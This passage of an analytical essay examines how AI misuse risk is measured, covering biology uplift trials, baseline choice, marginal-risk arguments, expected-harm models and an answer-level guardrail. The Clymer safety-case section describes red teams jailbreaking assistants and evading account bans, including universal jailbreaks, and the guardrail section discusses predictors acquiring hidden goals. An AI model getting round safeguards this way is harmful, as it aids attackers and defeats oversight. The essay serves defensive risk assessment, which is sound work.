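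### Ten people and two attempts

A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how unstable a ratio can be. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. The work took about three days, and each person could try twice.

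On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it, so the uplift ratio was 3. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had succeeded, so the ratio fell to 1.3. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least as much as it did after the first attempt about 26% of the time, and by at least as much as it did after the second about half the time. Experts also gave hints to people who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups.

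Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies of this kind should record in detail where people get stuck and how they use the AI, rather than aim for statistical significance. They reasoned that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that outcomes are too hard to measure. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Researchers can learn from such observations how models fail, which they could not learn from a success rate.

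Their approach is useful for deciding where to put safeguards, but it can't be used to enforce a limit. If a regulator says that uplift may not exceed fivefold, somebody has to estimate the uplift and its uncertainty. Researchers can't get that estimate from a detailed account of ten people, however well they observed them.

They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, since a model can't show much uplift on a task that people manage without it. But the core tasks in the eight-week trial were too hard, and hardly anyone finished them with AI either. A good test task must also be fairly achievable with a dangerous model, which researchers can't know in advance.

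### Novices at a screen

Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between using AI and working without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and mostly did one task each, either with AI or without it. Everyone could use the internet.

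Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. The effect is still large, and far too large to be due to chance.

| Test | Internet only | With AI | Human experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
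| Practical virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with access to several models averaged 25.3%. Many of the novices had tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The measured uplift is therefore lower than an experienced user could get from the same models.

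The long virology task is the exception, and it bears on the argument that dangerous information is already on the internet. The researchers gave participants the key scientific paper for that task, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because participants only had to read the paper, not search for it. If so, part of what a model adds is finding and selecting public material that is hard for a novice to recognize. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions. But the other results already show that information can be online without being available to a novice, since both groups had the same internet.

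Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the people with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, but some of them may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

### Why the laboratory and the screen disagree

Both studies used models from mid-2025, so the age of the models can't explain the difference. On-screen tasks end when someone submits an answer, and language models are best at producing answers. In a laboratory, the person also has to keep cells alive, use unfamiliar equipment and notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in both groups of the eight-week trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate manual techniques.

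A model's large effect on one step can also be hard to detect in a trial that measures only whether people complete the whole project. Suppose a project has two independent steps. A model raises the chance of completing the first from 20% to 80%, but doesn't help with the second, which succeeds 5% of the time. The chance of completing both rises from 1% to 4%. This is still a fourfold increase, but the difference is only three percentage points, compared with 60 for the first step alone, and a trial would need about 700 people per group to detect it reliably.

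That can't fully explain the result of the eight-week trial, whose interval excludes a fourfold gain on the core tasks. Some of the missing uplift came from bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on how participants chose which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join, a step that needs no manual skill.

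In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right pieces, but only 12 of them (21%) assembled the DNA correctly, which suggested that hands-on work was the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces and then used those. By the new count, only 29 people had used the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The true effect of manual difficulty probably lies between what the two counts imply, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

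The reanalysis matters for a safety limit because a model's advice can improve faster than people's laboratory skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This is a judgment based on experience rather than an experiment, but the eight-week trial gives it some support. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be much harder.

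A null result for novices is also weak evidence about people who know more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and recognize bad answers. In the eight-week trial, prior experience in biology made no detectable difference to how much AI helped, but all the participants were close to beginners.

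### What breaks the measurement

**Stand-in tasks.** Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so every trial uses a safer task that is supposed to resemble the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring each task on 18 features, such as complexity and required expertise, and using a formula to calculate how similar two tasks are from their scores. Another formula converts the similarity into a probability that uplift on the safe task predicts uplift on the dangerous one. In their example, a similarity of 0.78 gives a probability of 88%.

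The numbers in that example are invented, as Vaccaro and colleagues say. To get real ones, researchers would have to measure uplift on both the safe and the dangerous task in each pair, but nobody can run the dangerous one. Researchers can check the method only on pairs of safe tasks and hope that it extends to dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest a low standard. They would accept a stand-in task whose results have a correlation of 0.25 with those of the target task, which would explain about 6% of the variation in the target.

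Stand-ins also leave out parts of a real project. Participants in the eight-week trial were given a laboratory and materials and did the steps as separate exercises, so the trial did not test whether AI would help someone set up a laboratory or obtain supplies without attracting attention.

If people in the control group secretly use a model, the baseline success rate rises, so the uplift appears smaller and the model looks safer than it is. Suppose the true success rates are 10% without AI and 50% with it, and one in five control participants uses AI. The control group's rate rises to 18%, and the measured ratio between the groups falls from 5 to 2.8.

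Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and network they provided. Four of the 76 control participants still admitted to occasional AI use in an exit survey, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion. Zhang and colleagues could track use of their own platform but couldn't rule out use of AI elsewhere. They considered it unlikely because most people doing written tasks were hourly, on-site staff who couldn't earn a bonus by cheating.

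Before 2026, most uplift trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic laboratory study with eight people that found no evidence of uplift, and an earlier trial with 30 experts in three groups that found no significant uplift. By the sample-size formula above, groups of ten could reliably detect only very large effects, such as a rise from 10% to about 75%, so a developer who wants a null result can get one by recruiting few people.

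**Models replaced before results appear.** The eight-week trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. The researchers gave the AI group GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as soon as those models came out, so the group's tools changed during the trial. Four new leading models launched in that time, according to a post by one of the trial's senior researchers published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

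The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The METR post argues that finding people to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, and suggests running them about twice a year. Cheaper tests would cover the models released in between. If a trial then revealed a problem, the developer could strengthen the model's safeguards, but only if it still controlled the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't recall those copies if a trial reveals a problem six months later.

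Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from test scores:

U = β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

Here BM₁ to BMₙ are a model's scores on n standard tests, and the β values, which researchers estimate from past trials, measure how much each score contributes. The formula would give an immediate estimate for a new model. But each trial of a model gives only one value of U, so estimating the β values for ten tests would require results for at least ten models, preferably many more. The eight-week trial is also a reason for caution about the method, because good scores on biology tests had led most experts to expect more uplift than the researchers found.

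### Choosing the baseline

Even a perfect trial needs a baseline to compare the model with. Suppose a new model lets 11% of novices complete a harmful task. We could compare that result with three baselines.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet with no AI | 2% | 5.5 | 9 points |
| Ordinary tools, including older public models | 8% | 1.4 | 3 points |
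| The strongest rival model | 10% | 1.1 | 1 point |

Under a fivefold limit, the model fails on the first row and passes easily on the others. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much AI has added altogether, and the third measures how much this release adds to what an attacker can get today.

A baseline with no AI changes little over time, but it is becoming artificial, because search engines now show AI answers above their results and researchers have to block them. A baseline of existing tools is more realistic, but it changes with every release. A rival model is a fair baseline only if attackers can get as much help from it as the comparison assumes. If the rival's safeguards block most dangerous requests, comparing the two models with safeguards off sets the baseline too high.

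Reflection AI, which publishes its models' weights, used rival models as the baseline for measuring uplift from its first model, Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without scientific training spent five hours planning how to reconstruct the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival whose weights are also public. An expert graded the plans against 14 indicators of whether they would work.

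The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI warned that the result was not statistically significant and concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

That conclusion is hard to support, because nobody in the trial worked without AI. Low scores do limit how much either model could have helped, since a person's gain can't exceed their final score. But even if none of ten Beam users wrote a good plan, the share of novices who could write one with Beam might be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The person who scored 56 is also a reason for concern about Kimi K3, the comparison model.

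The company's other tests show how a high score can mean less uplift as other models improve. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, about twice the 31% that the test's makers give as a reference for human experts. That would look alarming if human experts were the only baseline, but all 13 models tested beat the experts' figure, and Beam, which scored highest, was only 0.3 percentage points above the next. Reflection AI weighed these results with others, including how often Beam refused dangerous requests, and judged Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline".

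### The ratchet

Suppose a regulator compares each model with the one before it, and allows a release if it raises attackers' success by no more than 1.5 times. Ten models follow one another, and each makes attackers 1.2 times as successful as the last. Every one of them passes. Together they multiply success by

1.2¹⁰ = 6.2

If 5% of attackers succeeded at the start, 31% succeed at the end. A fivefold limit measured from a fixed starting point would have stopped the ninth model, which brings the total uplift to 5.2 times.

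Developers could also meet a stricter limit by releasing models more often. Twenty increases by a factor of about 1.1 compound to the same total as ten by a factor of 1.2. If several companies each compare their new model with the best rival model, the baseline rises faster than any one company raises it.

No realistic trial would detect the individual steps. To find a rise from 5% to 6% with the power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, researchers would need about 13,500 people in each group. Researchers who ran ten trials of 20 people in a row would accurately report no significant difference each time.

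### The dispute over marginal risk

Companies often call the risk that a release adds its "marginal risk". Reflection AI says it applies a marginal-risk framework throughout its safety assessment to avoid introducing risk "beyond what is already in the ecosystem". The main argument for this approach is that a developer can change only its own contribution. If attackers can already get the same help from a public model, withholding a new one deprives ordinary users of its benefits and leaves the attackers just as capable.

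Critics object that people don't reason this way about other dangerous activities. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses carelessly can't excuse itself by pointing to another that is just as careless. Critics also note that only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so one company's share of a catastrophic risk may be significant. And if every company accepts this reasoning, none has to work on the obvious alternative, an agreement not to build systems with unacceptable risks.

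Their claim about shares is only partly right, because one company's marginal risk can be much smaller than an equal share of the total. Suppose three public models are equally useful to an attacker, and any one of them raises the chance of success from 1% to 50%. Removing one changes nothing, because the attacker can use another. Each company's marginal contribution is therefore zero, although together the models add 49 percentage points. This strengthens the case against relying on marginal risk, because all three companies could truthfully report that they had added nothing.

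OpenAI has written a version of the marginal argument into its rules. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

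These conditions address some of the criticism, since they prevent OpenAI from copying the least careful company, but they don't specify how much more protective its safeguards must remain. If several companies adopted the same rule, one careless release could lead each of them to weaken its safeguards a little and cite the others as justification. A company's full contribution to the risk would then include the weaker safeguards that its release allowed rivals to adopt, which no trial of its own model can measure.

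The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. A company deciding alone whether to release a model has good reason to ask what would change if it did. A regulator can set rules for every company at once, so it doesn't have to treat the rivals' models as fixed. A regulator that assessed the three public models in the example one at a time would approve them all, but if it assessed them together before release, it could prevent the whole increase. Once the weights are public, even the regulator can't undo the increase, and the marginal calculation becomes the right one for the next model.

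## Expected harm: models that run from misuse attempts to damage

Uplift shows how much a model improves an attacker's chances, but not how many people will try or how much damage a success would do. A risk model combines all of these by multiplication:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and each has a 0.01% chance of success. Expected harm is 20 × 0.0001 × 1,000, or 2 deaths a year. If an AI assistant raises the chance of success to 0.02%, expected harm rises to 4, so the assistant adds 2 expected deaths a year. Nobody dies in almost every year, because an attack succeeds on average once every 500 years without the assistant and once every 250 years with it.

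Unlike a limit on the uplift ratio, a limit on expected harm can help a developer divide its safety effort among very different dangers. As Koessler and colleagues point out, harm from a cyberattack and harm from a virus can both be measured in deaths or dollars, so the developer can put its effort where it prevents the most harm.

### Attackers who run out of time

An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) base a risk model on this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In their example, a hypothetical developer has an assistant that could help with a large-scale attack, and must show that the assistant's safeguards keep the added harm below a threshold. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a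 misuse attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

The model needs four inputs:

- a, the expected number of misuse attempts per year
- D, the expected damage per success, in deaths, dollars or another unit
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that attackers are willing to spend
- p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it

Experts estimate a, D, f(t) and the success curve p(t) for attackers without the assistant. They then use tests of the assistant's abilities, which could include uplift trials, to estimate a higher success curve for attackers who have it without safeguards. For any of these curves, the expected harm is

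R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the chance of success averaged over patient and impatient attackers. The added harm is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R without the assistant.

To find the success curve for the protected assistant, the developer measures how much the safeguards delay an attacker. Specialists choose a set of harmful requests, and a red team of paid testers tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give.

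Clymer and colleagues suggest testing account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend too little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, a tester who would have lost an account keeps it but gets a time penalty. Another red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

Let Q be the number of useful requests an attacker makes per day with the unprotected assistant, and E(r) the total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Without safeguards, an attacker completes r requests in r/Q days. With them, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days. The protected curve is therefore the unprotected curve, delayed:

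p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

For example, 300 requests at 10 a day take 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after 60 days instead of 30. An attacker willing to spend only 30 days gives up before reaching it.

The table applies this to the 20 attempts, with invented success rates and safeguards that double the time an attacker needs.

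| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts a year | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 3 months | 6 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.07% | 0.30% | 0.11% |
| Average chance of success | – | 0.01% | 0.069% | 0.02% |
| Expected deaths a year | – | 2 | 13.8 | 4 |

With safeguards, an attacker who spends six months on an attempt has the same 0.11% chance of success as one who spends three months without them, because the first attacker spends half the time evading the safeguards. The safeguards reduce the added harm from 11.8 expected deaths a year to 2.

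Clymer and colleagues' formula for risk without the assistant appears to contain a mistake. It uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, although they have just defined a separate curve for attackers who have no assistant. In the example, the printed formula would give a starting risk of 13.8 deaths instead of 2, so releasing the assistant would seem to save 9.8 lives a year. Because safeguards can only slow attackers down in this model, the printed formula could never show that a release adds harm. The written explanation makes clear that they meant the no-assistant curve, because it starts from a world where the developer has not deployed the assistant.

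Even the corrected formula can mislead. If safeguards waste enough of an attacker's time, the curve for using the safeguarded assistant falls below the curve for working unaided, and the assistant again seems to save lives. A sensible attacker would stop using it, so a cautious developer should use the higher of the two chances of success, with the assistant or without it.

### What happens after release

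Clymer and colleagues list six simplifying assumptions. They accept that some are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. If a capable assistant led 20 more people to try, the protected assistant in the example would lead to 40 × 0.0002 × 1,000 = 8 expected deaths a year. It would add 6 deaths instead of 2, with no change in any attacker's chance of success. To be conservative, the developer has to include these extra attackers in a.

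Another assumption is that an assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. The model also leaves out attackers who could succeed in less than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem.

For slow attacks, the harm model helps a developer plan for the failure of its safeguards. Once an assistant is public, many more people look for jailbreaks, and someone may publish a universal one, a simple method that gets the assistant to answer any question. If that happened in the example, expected deaths would rise from 4 a year to 13.8, but not immediately, because attackers would still need months to finish.

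Clymer and colleagues simulated this delay with example values. Attackers began on random dates, and after a universal jailbreak appeared, the annual risk took about three months to pass the threshold. A developer who noticed the jailbreak and fixed it or restricted access within a month would have stayed below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release, with money to buy jailbreaks that criminals are selling, so that the developer can update the risk estimate.

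### A dollar estimate for cybercrime

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues use risk models to compare the limits that different companies have set. They divide cybercrime into ten pathways, such as phishing and ransomware. For each pathway, they multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without AI, then add up the differences across pathways.

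Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It comes from an analysis that reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for global spending on security. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, in 859,532 complaints. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound because many victims never report a crime. The totals also differ in scope, since the baseline is global and includes the cost of defence.

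The estimate of added harm is proportional to the baseline, so it would have been 30 times smaller if the researchers had started from the FBI figure.

One estimate is that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion of damage a year. The evidence for its ability includes completing a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish in 6 of 10 attempts. That rate does not directly show how often real attacks would succeed.

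About 73% of the added damage comes from common, low-skill crimes such as phishing and simple malware. Defenders also use AI against these crimes, but the calculation does not subtract any damage this prevents. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

The researchers acknowledge that they set most of the inputs themselves, including the extra attacks that AI makes possible, the split of damage between pathways and the effect of restricting access. They adjusted the pathway figures to add up to $500 billion, so the detail in the model doesn't independently support that total.

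### Why biology produces no number

Anterola and colleagues use the same multiplication for biological attacks, with deaths and injuries in place of dollars, but do not fill in the values. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion of detection. An attacker has to complete all six, so the chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded.

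Some stages offer alternative routes. An attacker might synthesize a virus, take it from a laboratory's collection or find it in nature. If each route independently had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − (1 − 0.1)³ = 27%

A model that included only one route would make this stage look nearly three times as hard as it is. Experts disagree about how many real alternatives attackers have, so they can disagree about the final risk even if they agree about each route.

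The main obstacle is that nobody has observed any of the three quantities being multiplied. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that their measured frequency is effectively zero. Nobody has recorded how often people complete the whole chain, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. People who build a biological risk model therefore have no outcomes to compare it with.

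Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the evidence that a usable limit would require, without proposing such a limit. The evidence is chiefly expert estimates of how much AI helps at the acquisition, formulation and delivery stages, where physical work and practical skill are the main barriers. No standard set of these estimates exists. Researchers would combine them in a simulation, and the limit might apply if AI doubled the chance of success even in a fairly pessimistic scenario.

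### The argument that nobody can measure expected harm

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can use the frequency of similar past events, derive the number from a reliable theory, or rely on personal judgement. Their essay is about human extinction caused by AI, but the same distinctions apply to models of misuse risk.

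Insurers have data on how often car accidents have happened, and fraud investigators have similar data on fraud. Scientists who estimate the danger from asteroids have data on thousands of small impacts and a physical theory that lets them extrapolate to large ones. A model of a biological attack divides it into stages, but the probability of each stage comes from judgement, and multiplying these probabilities does not make them more reliable.

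Waiting for evidence from real attacks would take too long. In the example with 20 attempts a year, the chance of a decade without a successful attack is 98% if each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, and 96% if it has a 0.02% chance. A decade without a successful attack would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the assistant had doubled the chance of success. Ruling out the higher rate with 95% confidence would require about 750 years without a success. An uplift trial of the whole attack, even if it were legal, would need about 390,000 people in each group.

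Unlike physical hazards such as metal fatigue, attackers also adapt to safeguards. When a company blocks one method, criminals may switch to another. A success rate from last year describes last year's attackers, safeguards and jailbreaks. If a risk model covers only one method of attack, a low estimate may only mean that attackers will use a different one.

It may also be impossible to tell how much of the damage is due to AI. The $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues attribute to a model is well within the uncertainty about existing cybercrime, so annual totals could not confirm or refute it. For a single crime, investigators could apply the legal "but-for" test, which Koessler and colleagues discuss, and try to determine whether the harm would have occurred without the model. They may find the attacker's conversations with an assistant and still not know whether a search engine would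 have been enough.

Expert forecasts are the main substitute for data, and they differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong records of prediction) estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people.

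The median expert put it at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. That increase would raise expected deaths from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500. Most participants thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030. OpenAI's model o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Forecasters made the opposite error about practical help, expecting too much of it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of the eight-week laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 16%. Overestimating practical help makes a risk estimate too high, and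 nobody knows whether this cancels out the effect of expecting abilities too late, which makes it too low.

Parry and colleagues also asked experts to forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. A quarter of the forecasts were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, those probabilities correspond to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year, so whether the risk exceeded a threshold of 100 would depend on which expert's forecast was used.

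Even among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, forecasts varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.01% to 0.725%. The range narrowed considerably after the participants saw the trial results and each other's predictions, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. But seeing each other's predictions may have brought the participants closer to agreement without making them more accurate. The question also included accidental leaks from laboratories, so the forecasts do not measure misuse alone.

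A longer record of predictions would not show who is best at forecasting very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a standard scoring method, the first would have a 95% chance of outscoring the second only after around a hundred million forecasts.

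Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use such probabilities to justify burdensome restrictions, because governments cannot explain the numbers to the people affected. They accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. Their argument is much stronger for pandemics than for phishing.

### What an uncertain estimate can still do

Defenders of risk models can answer that releasing a language model means accepting some level of risk, whether or not anyone calculates it. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make these judgements implicitly. Writing down risk estimates lets other people see and dispute them, although it doesn't make them accurate.

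A developer can also show that a model is within a limit without an exact estimate, as long as the true value is lower than the estimate. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend inputs that overstate the danger, such as testers who are better at jailbreaking than novices would be. But the effects of cautious inputs multiply. If a developer in the earlier example assumed 50 attempts instead of 20, a rise in the success rate of 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.01, and 5,000 deaths per success instead of 1,000, the added harm would be 50 deaths a year instead of 2. Clymer and colleagues warn that excessive caution risks "crying wolf". The result also still depends on judgement about the worst plausible values, so it isn't a proven upper bound.

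Sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result with different inputs, can show whether uncertainty affects the decision. Anterola and colleagues compare their estimate of added harm with $1 billion a year, a reference figure they take from California law. Even if existing cybercrime costs only $100 billion, the low end of their interval, unrestricted access to the model would add $13.6 billion, so they are confident that the added harm exceeds the reference figure. Their conclusion about access for vetted customers is less certain because it changes within the plausible range of existing cybercrime costs.

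Varying one input at a time can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. At the low baseline, the result would reverse if errors in the other inputs together made the estimate 14 times too high. Two inputs that were each four times too high would be enough. The researchers follow methods that call for varying all the inputs at once in a simulation, but they have left that step for later work.

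Estimates may be more useful for comparing precautions than for measuring total risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept model weights private and protected their models against jailbreaks, and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. An expert who overstates the risk would still get the proportional reduction right, but only if they overstate it by the same factor in both cases.

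Koessler and colleagues' main recommendation is to use harm estimates when setting capability thresholds. A developer first decides how much added harm is acceptable, then uses a risk model to work out what abilities would cause that much, and finally tests for those abilities. Suppose the limit is one added death a year. With 20 attempts and 1,000 deaths per success, the chance of success may rise by no more than

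1 / (20 × 1,000) = 0.005 percentage points

No trial could detect such a small change directly. Experts would have to judge which abilities might produce it, such as reliably correcting a novice's mistakes at a difficult stage. The developer would then test the model for those abilities. The harm estimate is the reason for the threshold, but the release decision depends on a test that other people can repeat.

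If the risk model is wrong, the capability threshold may be in the wrong place, so Koessler and colleagues want developers to consider other evidence too, including expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design. They also suggest that a high harm estimate should trigger further steps, such as running more tests or notifying the board or a regulator, without automatically blocking a release. A company could ask different experts about each stage of an attack and combine their answers itself, to make it harder for anyone to steer the overall harm estimate.

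Anterola and colleagues follow this advice for cyberattacks. Their proposed minimum standard contains no dollar figure. It would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed the whole simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, and they say this rule would stand even if their harm estimates changed. They want a confidence interval to keep one lucky run from triggering the rule, but the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so it would not prevent this.

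### Predicting the harm from each answer

Risk models estimate the harm from releasing a whole AI system. Another approach is to estimate the harm from each answer just before a user sees it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that would do this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its core is a predictor, an AI model that estimates how likely statements are to be true. They want to train it to draw the conclusions that the evidence supports, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers on the world.

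A filter, which they call a guardrail, decides whether to release each prediction:

1. The designers name a harmful event H, such as an epidemic that someone causes deliberately.
2. The predictor estimates the probability of H if the system gives the answer, and the probability if it abstains.
3. Software converts both probabilities into log-odds and subtracts one from the other.
4. If giving the answer raises the log-odds by at least a set amount, α, the system withholds it.

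Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which for a probability p are p / (1 − p). The quantity that the guardrail limits is

increase = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

with any negative result counted as zero. Suppose α is 0.69, which is roughly the logarithm of 2. The guardrail then blocks answers that would approximately double the odds of the harm.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance if released | Increase in log-odds | Added probability | Decision |
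|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 1.10 | 2 in a million | Withhold |
| 10% | 18% | 0.68 | 8 percentage points | Release |

The guardrail blocks the answer that adds 2 in a million and allows the one that adds 8 percentage points, because log-odds measure relative change. The second answer adds 40,000 times as much expected harm if the damage is the same in both cases. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. A much smaller α would block both answers, but it would also block many that add a negligible amount to a tiny risk.

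Small increases can also add up over many answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold, A_safe, for the whole period of use. It limits how far the system may raise the log-odds of H compared with one that never answers anything. They call a predictor dangerous if it would exceed A_safe even with the guardrail in place, for example because it repeatedly underestimates the harm its answers would do. Their theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

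chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group predictors by their performance on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the predictors' settings come from the random process that starts training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, but they don't measure them.

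The guarantee of safety depends on several assumptions:

- Training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors. The theorem takes this as a premise. The researchers think it plausible because training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause, but they concede that this property is hard to confirm from a predictor's behavior.
- The harm requires many coordinated errors or very large ones. If one ordinary mistake could cause it, dangerous predictors might be common.
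- An ideal predictor, which drew exactly the conclusions that the evidence supports, would itself stay below A_safe. The rule for single answers does not ensure this.
- The evidence and the predictor's starting assumptions are not rigged to favor harmful conclusions.
- Abstaining is the cautious choice. This might fail if someone urgently needed medical advice.

Even then, the guarantee measures harm by probabilities based on the available evidence, which may differ from the true risk. If the evidence contains no sign of a hazard, an ideal predictor could miss it. The guarantee also covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, prompts designed to trick the system, and deliberate misuse of its answers.

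A developer could still use the guardrail against misuse by naming a harm that attackers might cause. But the predictor would then have to estimate the same unknowns that make risk models unreliable: how many users intend harm, how likely they are to succeed and what they could do without the answer.

Whether the limit applied to one answer or many would also matter a great deal. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask a certain question intends to carry out the attack from the earlier example, and the answer raises that person's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. One answer to an unknown user then adds one in a billion to the probability of a successful attack. If the chance of an attack that year was already 0.2%, the log-odds rise by only about 0.0000005, which is far too little for a limit with any ordinary α to block. A million such answers would raise the annual chance to about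 0.3% and the log-odds by about 0.4.

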